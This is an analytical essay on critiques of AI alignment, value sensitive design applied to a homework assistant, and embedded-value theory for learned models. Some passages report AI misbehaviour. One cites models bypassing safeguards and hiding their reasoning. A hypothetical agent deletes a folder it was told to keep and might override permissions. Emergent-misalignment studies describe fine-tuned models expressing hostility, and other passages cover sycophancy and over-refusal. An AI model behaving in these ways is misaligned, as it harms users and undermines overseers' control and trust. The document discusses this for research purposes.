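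Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, object to the word "alignment". An empty signifier, a term they take from the political theorist Laclau, is a word that people with different aims can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone opposes aligning AI with human values as long as nobody specifies the values. But a developer who collects training data has to specify them, and so has to decide whose values to use.

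Kirk and colleagues propose that developers state openly whether annotators judge answers in general, as in "which do you prefer?", or judge named qualities such as honesty. Developers would also state whether they define those qualities in detail or let annotators interpret them. For instance, OpenAI gave its reviewers detailed guidelines on political bias, while Anthropic's early project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless". Publishing these decisions would show outsiders who had made a choice, but not whether the choice was right.

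Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concentrate on the goals that developers usually name: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They argue that training for one can damage another:

- An assistant that helps with everything will help with harmful requests, while one that avoids all harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.
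- Fluent, friendly replies are easier to use, but phrases such as "I'm sorry" may lead people to believe that the program has feelings.
- Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so training on their preferences can cost the assistant some honesty.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call value alignment "an impossible task" from a purely technical point of view, because people also interpret these goals differently and use assistants in an endless variety of situations. They want developers to build smaller models with limited purposes, whose requirements people can specify and negotiate.

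Some of their objections are weak. They say that asking raters which of two answers is less harmful implies tolerating harm, but one of the two may be harmless. Refusing the Linux question is a plain error, since nobody is in favour of it. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), has "tensions" where the earlier abstract had "tensions and contradictions". The milder wording is more accurate, because one assistant could be both more helpful and less harmful than another, even if some trade-off remained.

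In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, Dai (2023) blames commercial incentives and argues that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Dai compares reinforcement learning from human feedback to focus groups. A company that sells a chatbot can settle for a rough average of what people find helpful, which is easier than dealing with their disagreements. Dai doubts that this work does much to prevent a catastrophe, because it changes how a chatbot sounds more than what the underlying model can do.

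### The argument the critics share

These critics differ in emphasis, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. To train a system, developers need a standard that says which behaviour is better.
2. On some questions, the people affected disagree about the standard, and they would still disagree if they all had the same facts.
3. No improvement in training methods can show whose view should prevail.
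4. Developers who train the system anyway put one standard into effect, and phrases such as "aligned with human values" hide the fact that they chose it.
5. So developers who treat such a question as a technical problem make a decision that is not theirs alone to make.

The formalism trap supports premise 3. Kirk and colleagues make the best case for premise 4. The survey of 94 alignment papers also supports it, since most of those papers didn't name a group whose values a model should follow. Dai explains why companies might leave the choice of group hidden.

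The conclusion also depends on an assumption the critics seldom state, that a company should not settle a disagreement among its users by itself. Steingrüber and Baum gave a reason to doubt this in cases where users can easily switch to an assistant with different values. The assumption is much more plausible when the decision affects people who never chose the product.

### What defenders of alignment research can reply

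Much alignment research concerns a problem that exists whichever side wins a political argument. Dai quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, who defined "intent alignment" in 2018 as an AI trying to do what a person wants it to do. The definition doesn't specify who that person is or whether what they want is good. Until a system can reliably follow somebody's wishes, neither a parliament nor a company can reliably control its behaviour.

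Dai objects that the person may want something bad, and that intent alignment assumes an intent that is "known, clear, and uncontested". This is a good objection to the view that intent alignment is enough, but a researcher can still work on intent alignment as one part of the problem, just as a locksmith can make a reliable lock without deciding who should have the key. The technical work is not fully separate from the question of values because, as Gabriel argued, the choice of method can narrow the choice of values. Success would also raise the political stakes, since a fully obedient system gives more power to whoever commands it.

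By 2026, defenders of this approach could add that developers had found workable ways to convey intent to a model. When Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody knew how to express a goal such as happiness in terms that a computer could use. Language models learn much of a word's meaning from how people use it, and developers can now describe the behaviour they want in ordinary English. Models can also often infer an unstated wish. If a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, a model may infer that the dog has died and suggest asking a parent.

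That example also shows the limit of the technical achievement. The model's understanding of the situation removes one source of error, but some people would still want it to tell the child the truth, and others would leave that to the parents.

A system may also understand an instruction and not follow it. In the Axios report of November 2026, sources at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that their strongest internal models sometimes bypassed safeguards and hid their reasoning. Developers clearly had not chosen this behaviour and were struggling to prevent it. The critics' argument assumes that developers get the standard they train for, so it does not cover such cases. The omission is serious because a company that cannot control its model also cannot carry out a democratic decision about it.

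Other failures are less dramatic but just as unwelcome to everyone. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) give the example of image generators that drew hands with too many fingers. Critics made much of this error, which later models largely stopped making. They conclude that critics should not judge a system by one striking output. The example also suggests a rough difference between errors and value conflicts. Better models could resolve the complaint about hands because nobody wanted the extra fingers, but a more capable model will not end an argument about abortion.

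The critics' conclusion also creates a practical difficulty, because an assistant has to respond somehow. It can take a side, describe several positions or decline to answer, and people may object to any of these. Leaving the decision to others is also a choice. Anthropic relied on its crowdworkers' reading of "harmless", which gave their opinions an influence that other people's did not have. Deciding not to build a system also affects people, including those it would have helped.

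The critics should therefore accept that developers will make some of these choices, and ask that other people be able to see and change them. Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society reports that participants at a workshop Lazar helped organise asked how people could stay engaged with the rules that guide a model's training, as citizens do with a constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience. They also noted that community advocacy groups were largely missing from AI safety work.

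Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Albergotti adds that mixing them could make safety work a target in political disputes. Nelson replied that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" in a broad sense. Separate names seem useful because the two projects may need different methods. Jha and colleagues similarly ask researchers to identify the source and nature of a harm more precisely instead of relying on the word "alignment". Even with separate names, the projects may still be connected, and both may involve politics.

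### Abortion and a deleted folder

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether abortion is wrong, and someone else tells an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) to free up disk space but keep a folder of photographs. The agent deletes the photographs.

| Premise | The question about abortion | The deleted folder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers need a standard | Holds. Even describing both sides follows a standard | Holds. The agent should follow the user's instruction |
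| 2. People disagree about it | Holds. Many would still disagree if they had the same facts | Fails. The user and the developer both want the agent to keep the folder |
| 3. Better methods cannot settle it | Holds. They can make the answer consistent, but cannot say what it should be | Fails. A more reliable agent would have kept the folder |
| 4. Developers choose and hide the choice | Holds, unless they publish the default and their reasons | Fails. Nobody chose deletion |

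The argument works for abortion, but in the case of the folder it fails after the first premise. Calling the deletion a value conflict would be the opposite mistake, because deliberation among citizens would not have saved the photographs.

Lazar and Nelson's point about the surrounding system applies to both cases, however. The deletion did lasting harm only if there was no backup and someone had given the agent permission to delete files. Making the folder read-only might have prevented the deletion. This would be a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because it would leave the agent's tendency to ignore instructions unchanged. It might also be temporary, since a more capable agent could find a way to change the permissions.

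### A test, and two cases that defeat it

An investigator can sort most complaints about a system's behaviour by asking whether the people affected agree about what the system should have done, and whether it did what the people directing it intended. To answer the first question, the investigator should give everyone affected the same facts and then ask each of them separately. To answer the second, the investigator should repeat the request many times, because a single reply may be a fluke, as Offert and Dhaliwal warn.

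| | The system did what its directors intended | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected agree on what it should do | Nothing to repair | Failure of control: the deleted folder, the refused Linux question |
| They disagree | Conflict among people: a deliberate default on abortion | Both: an unintended political lean |

The political lean shows why the questions need separate answers. If developers did not intend it, they have a technical reason to find the cause and learn to control it. Once they can move a model left or right, as Gaebler and colleagues could, they still have to decide where to put it, and the only problem left is that people disagree about where that should be.

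The two sides of a conflict may not have equally good claims. Grok did what some users asked when it turned photographs of women into sexualised images, and the women were right to object. The test shows only that making Grok more obedient would not have helped them.

Flattery is harder to classify. A user may enjoy an assistant's praise today and wish next week that it had warned her. The investigator would find that she and the assistant agree on the first day, but a week later she would report a failure. Her partner may object on both days. The test assumes that each person has one settled view, but preference tuning often collects the view people have within seconds of reading a reply.

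The test also fails when people agree about every case but disagree about how often to risk an error. Suppose developers have the agent ask for confirmation when it is unsure, to prevent deletions like that of the folder. If a wrong deletion would cost a user L, an interruption costs c, and the chance that a deletion is wrong is p, then asking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c/L. Someone who would lose $1,000 of work, and for whom an interruption costs $1, wants the agent to ask whenever the risk is above 0.1%. Someone with the same interruption cost but good backups, who would lose only $10, wants it to ask only when the risk is above 10%.

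Both think every wrong deletion is an error, so they don't disagree on the first question, yet they want different agents. If each works alone, a setting can satisfy them both. In a shared folder, the person who puts up with the interruptions may not be the one who loses the files, and the limit then determines how much of the burden each one bears.

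## How would value sensitive design change the making of an assistant?

Value sensitive design asks designers to identify the people a system would affect before they settle on a design. If an agent works in a shared folder, for example, the people who share it have different stakes in how often the agent asks for permission, and some of them may never use the agent. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, call the people who use a system direct stakeholders and those who are affected but don't use it indirect stakeholders. Designers have to give reasons for including or leaving out a group.

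Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. One team analysed who had a stake in a phone app for bus passengers and found that the drivers mattered a great deal. Another team asked people to judge an app that lets parents keep track of their teenagers, first as a parent using the app and then as the parent of a child whose friend's parents used it.

The method combines three kinds of investigation, and a team goes back and forth between them:

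- Conceptual investigations work out who the stakeholders are and what the relevant values mean.
- Empirical investigations study the people and the setting, using interviews, surveys, observation or experiments.
- Technical investigations examine how an existing technology supports or hinders a value, or design a new one to support it.

AI developers already do a lot of technical work, and they do empirical work of a sort when they collect preferences from raters. They often do less to work out what their values mean. According to *Desired behaviors*, Anthropic's researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria partly because the words were "simple and memorable".

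Friedman and her colleagues also ask designers to distinguish three sources of values: the project's declared aims, the designers' own convictions, and what stakeholders care about. The designers of a computer simulation for planning land use and transport tended to favour the environment, but the project was supposed to treat the environment and economic development even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to check that the project did so. An AI company that used this method would have to declare its commercial aims, such as getting users to come back, and compare them with what its users need.

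### From a value to a requirement

A value such as privacy is too general for an engineer to build from directly. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a values hierarchy that makes it more specific. Below the value are norms, which define what respecting it means in a particular setting, and below those are design requirements specific enough to build and check. Designers can also start from the requirements and ask what each one is for, which can uncover values that nobody had stated.

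The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) summarises a lecture in which he used housing for hens as an example. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. But 450 square centimetres is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage can meet the requirement and we may still doubt that the hens are well.

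The institute's summary suggests adding a level between the value and the norms, for the designers' chosen conception of the value. In van de Poel's example of a health app, the norms depend on what the designers take privacy to mean. If it means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users must be able to decide who sees what, and to change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, the designers first have to find out what people expect, for instance that a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not.

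### An assistant for homework

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that helps 13-year-olds with mathematics homework. Pupils are direct stakeholders, as are teachers who set exercises through it. Indirect stakeholders include parents, classmates who don't have the assistant, and teachers who mark the work without knowing how pupils did it. After talking to these groups, the team decides to design for learning and autonomy.

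Each value has more than one conception. Learning could mean handing in correct work, or being able to solve similar problems later without help. The team picks the second, because producing correct homework doesn't require a teaching tool. Autonomy could mean choosing what kind of help to get, or becoming able to work independently. The team picks the first, because pupils complained in interviews about software that ignores what they ask for. The table breaks both values down into requirements.

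| Level | Learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The pupil can later solve similar problems without help | The pupil chooses what kind of help to get |
| Norm | Leave the pupil the step that the exercise is meant to teach | Explain the kinds of help on offer and respect the pupil's choice |
| Instruction to raters | Prefer the answer that leaves this step to the pupil | Prefer the answer that gives the help the pupil asked for, without a lecture |
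| Evaluation before release | Scores on a test a week later without the assistant, compared with pupils who used an ordinary one | Share of pupils who know what help they can choose and say they got it |
| Monitoring after release | Repeat the test every term, and look for pupils who fake an attempt to get the solution | Track how often pupils change the default, and how many give up halfway |

The instructions change what raters teach the model. Suppose a pupil writes "Solve 3x + 5 = 20". The assistant could subtract 5, divide by 3 and give x = 5, or it could ask what the pupil could subtract from both sides. A rater asked only which answer is better may well choose the complete solution, but one following the learning instruction would choose the question. The same raters would then produce different preference data, and the reward model would learn to score hints higher.

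Raters cannot see whether pupils learn, though, because they judge an answer in seconds and learning here means what a pupil can do a week later. The delayed test therefore checks the norm as well as the model. If pupils who get hints do no better on it than pupils who get full solutions, the team has to reconsider the norm, even if the assistant follows the instructions perfectly.

Reading the table upwards is useful too. If the instructions also told raters to prefer replies that end with an invitation to continue, the team would have to say what that was for. The invitation might help pupils learn, but if its purpose were to keep them in the app, the team would have found a commercial aim it had not declared.

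### When the pupil just wants the answer

One evening a pupil writes: "It's due in ten minutes. Just give me the answer." The learning instruction favours a hint, and the autonomy instruction favours the solution. Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with a conflict between values:

- *Optimise.* The team puts both values on one scale and looks for the best total. Someone has to decide how much learning is worth a given loss of choice.
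- *Satisfice.* The team sets a minimum for each value, for example that pupils must do better on the delayed test than those without the assistant, and that nobody has to ask for a solution more than twice. Any design that meets both minimums is acceptable.
- *Respecify.* The team looks for another adequate reading of a value that removes the conflict. If autonomy means becoming able to work independently, a hint serves both values.
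- *Innovate.* The team looks for a new design that avoids the conflict. The assistant could give the solution now and set a similar problem the next day, or let pupils decide at the start of term how strict it should be with them.

Respecifying autonomy can amount to defining the pupil's objection away, since she still asked for one thing and got another. The innovations are better because she keeps some choice, though the team would have to test whether pupils do the second problem.

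Friedman and her colleagues would also consider changing the rules around the technology, which an engineer who only adjusts the model could overlook. In a project at a large software company, employees were unsure about contributing to a shared knowledge base, partly because they worried about their reputations. The designers added features such as anonymous posts and worked out management policies on whether contributions would count in annual reviews. A school could similarly give marks for attempting homework instead of for correct answers, so that a pupil with ten minutes left has less reason to ask the assistant for the solution.

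Stakeholders may also disagree, and the method handles this with a procedure called value dams and flows. The team first removes every option that even a small share of people strongly object to (the dams), then favours those that many people like (the flows). Suppose the team asks 100 pupils, parents and teachers about four designs.

| What the assistant does when a pupil asks for the solution | Strongly object | Like it |
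|---|---|---|
| Always gives it | 25 | 45 |
| Never gives it | 20 | 30 |
| Gives a hint, then the solution if the pupil asks again | 4 | 60 |
| Gives it and sets a similar problem the next day | 8 | 55 |

If it takes ten strong objections to make a dam, the last two designs remain. If it takes five, only the design with a hint remains, and if it takes three, none do. The method sets no number for a "small percentage", so the team has to choose one.

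Still, preference tuning handles disagreement quite differently. A rater who finds an answer intolerable usually counts the same as one who slightly prefers the alternative, and a low β can nearly eliminate the minority's answer. Value dams protect a minority that feels strongly, but they also give every small group a veto.

### What machine learning changes

The designer of an ordinary product can build in a requirement and inspect the result. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, explain why this is harder with a system that learns. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for closer inspection and wants it to be free from bias.

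If the designers leave ethnicity out of the data, they also have to leave out variables that stand in for it, such as postal codes. The training examples may still be unrepresentative, or the network may copy the prejudices of the officials whose decisions it learns from. Even if the designers solve all these problems, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it results from learning in a way that nobody foresaw, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network. Learning can also make a system lose values it once embodied, as van de Poel warned.

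They propose three changes to the method:

- Designers should start from principles written for AI, as well as from what stakeholders say, and use them as norms in the hierarchy. The principles they adopt include releasing a system in small steps and protecting it against people who game its inputs.
- Designers should distinguish values that a system must respect from values that it should promote. For the second kind, Umbrello and van de Poel suggest the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
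- The process should continue for as long as the system is in use, with monitoring and redesign.

The third change matters most for assistants. A homework assistant trained to give hints might learn to give vague ones, since a vague hint never gives too much away, even though no instruction to raters asked for vagueness. The company could release it in a few schools first and read what it tells pupils. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users would also have warranted this kind of monitoring. The Sustainable Development Goals help much less, because they include good education but don't specify whether an assistant should give a hint or an answer.

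Umbrello and van de Poel think the tax office's problem has partial technical solutions, such as training the network to be fair as well as to detect fraud. The homework team could similarly reward the model for both values. But this requires a measure of fairness or learning that a training program can use, so the designers must again decide which conception of the value to measure.

### What participants have contributed

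Most people cannot list their values on request, but they often know a bad answer when they see one. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) used this in working with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot. In a first workshop, four senior editors discussed their hopes and worries. They wanted reliable sources and a tone that suited younger readers, but these wishes were too vague to implement.

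For the second workshop, four editors, three of whom had attended the first, each edited three answers that a prototype had given to real users. One user had asked about train departures, and the prototype had described the history and geography of the stations before explaining that this was the wrong place to ask. The editors discussed their changes and drew up a list of principles. The researchers then showed them four answers written in deliberately unsuitable styles, including a social media style with emojis. The editors reacted strongly and said explicitly for the first time that the chatbot should not address readers directly or guess what they know.

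The workshop produced five values, which the group turned into twelve rules. For example, the value "Respect the reader's time and attention" fits the rule that an answer should open with a paragraph summarising the main points. The developers then replaced the chatty format with an impersonal one, mostly by changing the model's instructions and constraining its output, without retraining it. This move from values to rules to design changes is close to a values hierarchy in practice.

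Management cared at least as much about reaching young and less educated readers as about the editors' rules, and was more willing than the editors to depart from the formal style. No readers took part, so the workshops could not show whether the new format suited them. Enni and colleagues also admit that the editors had influence but no power, since management owns the project and can override their standard. They suggest that editors should co-own such projects and that nobody should be able to change the standard without a formal editorial process.

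In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) also asked people to react to model outputs. The Google DeepMind team, which included Gabriel, held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what they wanted from AI systems. They concluded that discussing outputs this way is valuable for bringing out norms that people hold but have not stated. Unlike most raters, the participants could hear each other's reasons. Such discussions do not guarantee that a developer will act on what participants say.

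For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers who used language models in their work kept diaries of replies that did not fit. They then met in four workshops of about three hours to identify the values at stake and imagine ways for users to respond. One researcher had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another had asked how to protect distressed participants in a study, and the model criticised the plan for not including people in a mental health crisis.

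The twelve participants proposed a map showing which part of the world an answer draws on, sliders for trading one value against another, and a limit on daily use. Some thought the right response was sometimes not to use the model. But several found it hard to turn a value into a workable feature, which is the step the values hierarchy is meant to help with. Nobody built the features, and the participants all came from the team's own academic networks. Some did not want to learn to write better prompts, so Arzberger and colleagues warn against making users responsible for repairing systems they did not build.

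These studies tell us that the method can bring out values and requirements. Whether it makes a better assistant is harder to establish. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, planned a direct test. Their procedure has three activities, in which developers and outsiders first work separately and then combine their results:

1. The developers list what the technology can do, the outsiders write stories about using it, and together they match the two.
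2. The outsiders identify and rank the values in the stories while the developers draft requirements. The group then uses dams and flows to agree on a set.
3. Both sides draft conversations and act them out.

For comparison, an independent designer would write a script from the same brief without the procedure, and the chatbot's intended users would rate both. In HIVE CAI Research Lab's *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI*, users rated the prototypes made with the procedure as 50% better aligned than a control with the values their creators intended, and 60% better aligned with the users' own values.

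This is the most encouraging result, but Sadek directs the lab that reported it, and the percentages are hard to interpret without the ratings behind them. A rise from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale would also be a 50% increase. A group that has spent hours on a script may also do better than one designer working alone, whatever method it uses. A scripted conversation does what its writers wrote, but a language model may not, and Sadek and colleagues say that future work needs to examine language models.

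### Whose values, and which of them count

Critics have long complained that value sensitive design does not say clearly who counts as a stakeholder. Almost anyone might be an indirect stakeholder in a homework assistant, including students' future employers. Friedman and her colleagues ask designers to give reasons for their choice of stakeholders, which lets outsiders challenge it, but the designers still choose whose reasons to hear. Van de Poel adds that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants and neglect people who are marginalised or not yet born.

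Another difficulty is the step from what people value to what is valuable. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that doesn't make discrimination a value to design for. Van de Poel therefore wants participants to examine together whether there are good reasons for the values they express. This is sensible, but a group that shares a prejudice may find its reasons for it convincing.

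Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory that could justify some values over others and settle conflicts between them. A year later Alan Borning, a co-author of the 2017 survey, and Michael Muller made what looks like the opposite criticism, that it relies too much on supposedly universal values. Friedman and her colleagues had proposed a list of thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. The list doesn't include learning, so a homework team that relied on it would have missed the team's main value.

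Van de Poel replies that both criticisms arise because designers work among people who disagree about values and are uncertain about morality. He thinks the method should not commit to one moral theory in that situation. He also points out that people can agree on requirements without agreeing on the reasons for them. A parent who cares about exam results and a teacher who cares about curiosity might both want the assistant to start with a hint.

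This answers the demand for a single theory, since a homework company that had to prove utilitarianism first would never build anything. It is less satisfying when people also disagree about the requirement. The outcome then depends on how the team sets the dams, weights and minimums, and the method gives no reason to prefer one setting to another. The team can at least record and explain its choice, which Friedman and her colleagues would count as "progress, not perfection".

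The method also starts once the decision to build something is made. At the lecture on hens, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed the question was important but said his approach did not cover it. For the same reason, a careful values hierarchy for a homework assistant does not address whether a school would do better to hire another teacher.

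He acknowledges that few projects have applied the method from beginning to end with several values and then evaluated the result, and that there is still no good way to check whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. The second gap may be easier to narrow for assistants than for most products, because a developer can send a model thousands of test requests and compare its replies with each requirement. But somebody still has to check the requirements against the value.

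### From one product to a billion users

The homework team knows its users are pupils, but a general assistant that receives "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" may be talking to a pupil, a parent checking homework, or an adult who needs the number. A norm that helps the pupil would annoy the others. Since norms are by definition specific to a setting, a general assistant needs many hierarchies and has to work out which one applies from a few lines of text.

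The main obstacle to consulting people is probably coverage, not cost. A developer that chose 200 settings and met eight people from each of ten affected groups in every setting would need 16,000 participants, which a large company could afford. But the developer would choose the settings and the groups, and many requests would not fit any of them.

Dams and flows become much harder to use with a billion users. At least 1% of them, or ten million people, will strongly object to any default on abortion or religion, so the procedure would rule out every default on those topics. It works better when each setting has its own dams, so that objections raised at a school limit its homework assistant and objections raised at an encyclopedia limit its chatbot.

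Large public consultations, such as Anthropic's, have mostly asked people about general principles near the top of the hierarchy, where agreement is easiest. Hardly anyone opposes learning or autonomy, and the team found its conflict only when it had to decide what to tell a pupil with ten minutes left.

Organisations that adapt a general model can do this detailed work for their own users, as the encyclopedia did, but only within what the model's developer has already trained into it. Enni and colleagues point out that the model arrives at least partly aligned with the values of the company that made it. An encyclopedia can instruct the model to stop addressing readers directly, but it had no say in the model's refusals, default opinions or sources of preference data.

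## Do these theories hold for systems that are learned?

Most theories of embedded values assume that someone chose an artifact's features for a reason. But an encyclopedia that adapts a general model inherits traits from the model's developer, some of which the developer did not choose either. If training produces an artifact's features, we have to either revise these theories or accept that traits nobody chose carry no values.

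### Van de Poel's artificial agents

Van de Poel extended the account he had developed with Kroes to AI systems. He starts from sociotechnical systems, which consist of artifacts, people and institutions (the rules people follow). He thinks AI systems also contain artificial agents, which act on their surroundings and adapt without human intervention, and technical norms, which are rules in code that regulate these agents much as institutions regulate people. When an AI assistant tidies the files on a computer, the trained model is the agent, and a setting that stops it from opening certain folders is a technical norm.

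A technical norm embodies a value under the same conditions as a dike does. A whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of components that people designed to serve it. The other components don't have to embody the value, so a read-only folder can help make a system safe even if the agent working in it is careless.

Van de Poel calls the loss of a value through adaptation "disembodying". He also says that agents built "top-down" from an ethical theory typically embody some values, while agents built "bottom-up", which learn their values from their surroundings, embody none at first and may pick up bad ones as well as good ones.

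Language models combine bottom-up pretraining with training on a constitution, which is closer to top-down. Van de Poel's claim about bottom-up agents is true of the base model almost by definition, because nobody designed its tendencies to serve a value. But the claim is useful to a developer only if later training can easily overwrite those tendencies, and we can test whether it can.

### What a reward model gets from its base model

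Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the reward model retains from the original. They tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They gave each one 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

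They then used word lists that experts had sorted into "agency" (individual goals) and "communion" (relationships). The Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. In one pair of models that a single developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama model's top answers were versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma model's were versions of "Love".

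To trace the difference back, the team rearranged the formula that links a reward to the reference model π₀ and the tuned model π:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

This works for any two models, so we can calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain ratio gives extreme scores to junk words that neither model would produce, so the team multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. Suppose Llama gives a word a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.05. The score is 0.275 × ln 10, or about 0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion has a far larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000007.

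For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest calculated reward, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models of different sizes. Two small models already differed in the same direction before any tuning, so the difference began in pretraining.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More data narrowed it further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly closed it. The same amount of data did not close the gap between either of them and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

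The base model therefore influences preference tuning through both the reward and the reference model. An engineer who chooses Llama because it performs well also takes on some of its priorities. How much this matters in conversation is uncertain, because the main tests scored single words and a reward model's priorities may not carry over to the assistant trained with it. Even so, developers should not assume that a base model has no priorities of its own.

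### Losing a value in training

The best evidence on disembodying comes from a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world in some answers to unrelated questions, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, since any further training can weaken a model's alignment. Both copies then completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. For that sentence, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure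 code described hunting the person down with a gun.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. The copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower on a ten-point scale of alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley and colleagues' rate of 20% came from eight questions picked after the fact. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%.

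The hostile answers appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced them, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill without a statistically significant loss of alignment, though a small loss could have gone undetected.

Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, which fits the idea that training eroded a value they already had, though they also had more to lose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. How misaligned a model becomes therefore seems to depend on its earlier training as well as on the insecure code.

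*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect of narrow training is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. The evidence shows that narrow training can undo alignment in some large models, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning does so.

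It also differs from Van de Poel's case of an agent that changes through its own interactions, because people ran these training sessions. A released assistant's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so a lasting loss of a value tends to come from an update or from retraining by an outsider. In Van de Poel's terms this is redesign, and whoever does it can check the result.

### Two verdicts on the same trait

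On Van de Poel and Kroes's account, the hostile GPT-4o fails to embody safety but does not embody a disvalue, because Betley and colleagues did not design it to be hostile. Later researchers, however, deliberately used the same training to produce misaligned models to study. Two models with identical parameters could therefore embody different values, which is the result Klenk found unacceptable in the case of the copied product.

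On Klenk's account, a model that recommends violence in normal use embodies a disvalue to some degree, regardless of anyone's intentions, because it makes harm easier. The degree depends on which questions count as normal, as the difference between 20% and 6% shows.

| Case | Intention account | Affordance account |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes hostile by accident | No disvalue, but it fails to embody safety | Some disvalue, depending on how often normal use brings out hostile answers |
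| Researchers repeat the training to get a hostile model | A disvalue | The same as for the accidental model |
| Developers stop training before hostile answers appear | No disvalue | Little or none |

The affordance account leads to the better conclusion about the model, but it is incomplete. An affordance is something a user can do, whereas the concern here is what the model does. For example, an agent that deletes someone's photographs gives nobody a new ability. The account therefore also has to cover what a system itself tends to do in normal use, which developers can estimate by sampling many replies.

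The intention account is still better for judging the developers. Betley and colleagues could hardly have foreseen their result, but a company that now fine-tunes a large model on insecure code without testing it does not have that excuse.

### Constraints on how a system changes

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, identifies three causes of unintended consequences: carelessness, ignorance that nobody could reasonably have avoided, and indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on future events or choices. Designing for values mainly addresses carelessness. He doubts that giving AI systems moral reasoning would solve the other two, because such reasoning was a long way off and because complex systems built to control their surroundings often produce more surprises.

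He proposes "meta-values" instead, which limit how a system may change over time. His candidates are reversibility, transparency, accountability and adaptability. He argues that designers should build them in as constraints that adaptation cannot remove. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because their meaning depends more on context and may change.

Reversibility applies well to language models. Van de Poel suggests that a system should store earlier versions of itself, and a saved copy let OpenAI withdraw the update that made its model flatter users. Early stopping also depends on copies saved during training. Transparency is harder to achieve, because a developer can record which data went into each run, but this won't fully explain a change whose cause researchers still dispute.

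The demand for immutable constraints is hard to meet within a model, because further training can alter any of its parameters. The constraints have to sit outside the model, for example as protected backups, logs and limits on who may start a training run. These don't bind people who download a published model. Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo what users did on the newer version's advice, and Van de Poel does not claim that it would.

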